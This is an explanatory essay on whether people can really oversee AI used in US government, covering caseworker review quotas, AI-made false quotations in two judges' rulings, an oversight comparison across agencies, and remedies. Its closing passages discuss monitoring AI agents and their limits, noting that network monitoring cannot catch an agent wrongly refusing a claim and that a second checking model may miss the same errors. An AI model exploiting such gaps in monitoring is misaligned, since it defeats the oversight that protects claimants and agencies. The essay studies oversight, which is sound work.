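A reviewer with 400 cases has to accept at least 95% of the software's recommendations, however good or bad they are. If the software is wrong about 40 people, at least 21 of them get the wrong result, even if she could spot every mistake at a glance. She has the formal authority to decide each case, but because of her workload, the software in effect decides most of them. A manager who saw the 95% figure might conclude that the software was accurate and raise the quota to 600.

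Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with their access kept to a minimum and the network constantly monitored. He may have meant technical work rather than decisions about people. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended keeping humans in the loop.

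### AI in judges' chambers

Courts give AI little formal authority, but judges and their staff can use it without telling anyone. Two US rulings in the summer of 2025 showed how this can go wrong. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit contained made-up quotations. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programs named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

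Lawyers in both cases pointed out the errors, and both judges withdrew their rulings. The judges did not publicly confirm that AI was involved until October, after the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked. Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Neals blamed a law student intern and banned staff from using AI for research and drafting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Both rulings had gone out before the usual checks in chambers.

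Lawyers could find these errors because judges publish their reasons and anyone can look up a quotation. If an AI summary had left out a helpful witness, the judge could have written a careful opinion with accurate citations, and nobody would have known why she never mentioned him.

Judges have good reasons to use AI, so a general ban is unlikely to last. Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Texas wrote a 130-page ruling in the traditional way, then had AI draft the findings of fact from the same public documents. He estimated that the parties could have had a checked ruling in two months instead of ten. He requires his staff to get his approval for new tools and to check AI output against a legal database. Other judges may have no such rules, and the parties can't tell whether their judge does.

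### Does fast adoption mean thin oversight?

The table compares five areas of government, mostly using US evidence. The entries are judgments, and the benefits row hides large differences between programs.

| | Outsiders know it exists | Someone tests it | People can contest it | Reviewers have time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Partly, since about half of the IRS's list is public | Partly, and outside auditors publish the gaps | Yes for a bill, no for being audited | Probably for audits |
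| Benefits | Partly, since lists omit formulas and many state tools | Unevenly | Yes on paper, but few people appeal | Often not |
| Courts | Rarely, since no inventory exists | Rarely, since judges choose their own tools | Yes, with lawyers on both sides | Less as caseloads rise |
| Policing and immigration | Partly, with sensitive tools withheld | Late, and agencies exempt many tools | Often only after the harm | Unknown, and sometimes minutes |
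| Defense | Hardly at all | Possibly well, but in secret | No, for people targeted | Sometimes seconds |

Defense has the thinnest oversight in disclosure and appeals. Armed forces may test their weapons more thoroughly than a welfare office tests a fraud model, and inspectors and members of Congress with security clearances can examine them, but outsiders can't tell how well any of this works. Among civilian functions, immigration enforcement has the thinnest oversight. Its tools can lead to detention within minutes, agencies have exempted many of them from the testing rules, and much of what the public knows about them comes from journalists and lawsuits.

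One pessimistic theory is that whatever makes agencies adopt AI quickly also weakens oversight. It fits some causes of adoption better than others. Staff shortages have both effects, because an agency with too few people to do the work also has too few to check the software. Buying a finished product can also have both effects. The IRS, for example, found that its own officials didn't know ID.me used AI. Political pressure probably has both effects too. Homeland Security's list of active AI use cases grew by nearly 37% in about half a year, to over 200, while ICE was using Mobile Fortify before its safeguards were finished.

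Good data make AI easier to oversee. An employer's report helps software find a mistake on a tax return, and it also helps the taxpayer show when the software is wrong. Fixed rules make oversight easier too, since a claimant can prove that an office miscalculated a formula much more easily than she can prove that an official misjudged her honesty. An agency that adopts AI because its work is easy to check should be easier to oversee than one that adopts AI because it is overwhelmed.

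Tax agencies are therefore a partial exception to the theory. The IRS adopts AI quickly, but taxpayers can appeal, and two sets of auditors publish reports on its software. Much of this would be unknown without those reports. Oversight inside the agency has been weaker. In March 2025 the IRS suspended its central reviews of AI projects, and it stopped checking the quality of its AI inventory after its AI governance team lost most of its staff. GAO found faults in 62 inventory entries. A new policy in February 2026 restored independent expert review, but only for high-impact systems.

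One of those faults shows how a tool tested for one purpose can be used for another without new testing. The IRS built a model to help choose tax returns for research audits, then began using it in two other divisions to choose taxpayers suspected of cheating. All three uses shared one inventory entry. A model that works well on a representative sample may make different mistakes on a group that officials already suspect, and a separate entry would have prompted someone to ask whether this one did.

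Veterans Affairs is another exception. It has more high-impact AI than any other agency and still met the April deadline, partly by withdrawing four systems from use. Many of its tools help doctors read scans, and medicine tested equipment on patients long before AI. Courts show nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts. They have adopted AI slowly as institutions and have the strongest appeals, but their oversight of private AI use in chambers is among the weakest in government.

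### Remedies and their costs

Most proposals improve only one part of oversight. The cheapest is a better inventory of AI systems. If each entry included the number of cases the system handled and how often officials overruled it, outsiders could spot tools that effectively make the decisions. But an inventory doesn't give caseworkers more time, and Canada's register shows that agencies will describe the technology in detail and say little about the people using it.

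Testing rules would be harder to avoid if agencies had to publish a reason for every downgrade. Bowman considers this the minimum. Someone outside the program, such as the inspector general, could also approve waivers and set an end date for each. This would cost little, but it would work only if the inspector had staff who understood the software and could not be fired for refusing a waiver.

Telling people that AI affected their case would make appeals more useful. Police would object, sometimes rightly, that early notice warns suspects. An agency could give notice once an investigation closes. For a face match, that would help a lawyer challenge the evidence, but it would not help someone already in detention.

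A caseworker who reviews 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Giving each one ten minutes would take more than eight caseworkers. A cheaper option is to let software approve straightforward claims alone and have people review only the refusals. If the software would refuse 60 of the 400, one caseworker would have eight minutes for each refusal. The agency would pay some claims it shouldn't, so it would have to audit a sample of approvals later.

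The agency can also test its reviewers by planting wrong recommendations, much as airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. It would have to correct these recommendations before any letter went out. Seeing errors more often should also help reviewers stay alert. It would be unfair to punish a caseworker for missing planted errors while giving her 600 cases a day.

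Software can do some of the checking, as Rojas suggests. Network monitoring can show that an agent opened a file without permission, but not that it wrongly refused a claim it had permission to read. A second model could reread the refusals faster than any official and without tiring, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, makes the most demanding proposal. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies assign them. He would require an agency to show evidence that human review works for a particular system before relying on it. Homeland Security could then no longer exempt a tool just by stating that an officer looks at the output. Small agencies would struggle to run such studies, so they would need to use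 results from larger agencies with the same software.

Few of these remedies would work in defense, where secrecy blocks most outside checks. Armed forces could still publish aggregate figures without revealing targets, such as the share of AI recommendations that officers rejected and the median time they spent reviewing each one. Inspectors with security clearances would have to verify the times, because an officer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.
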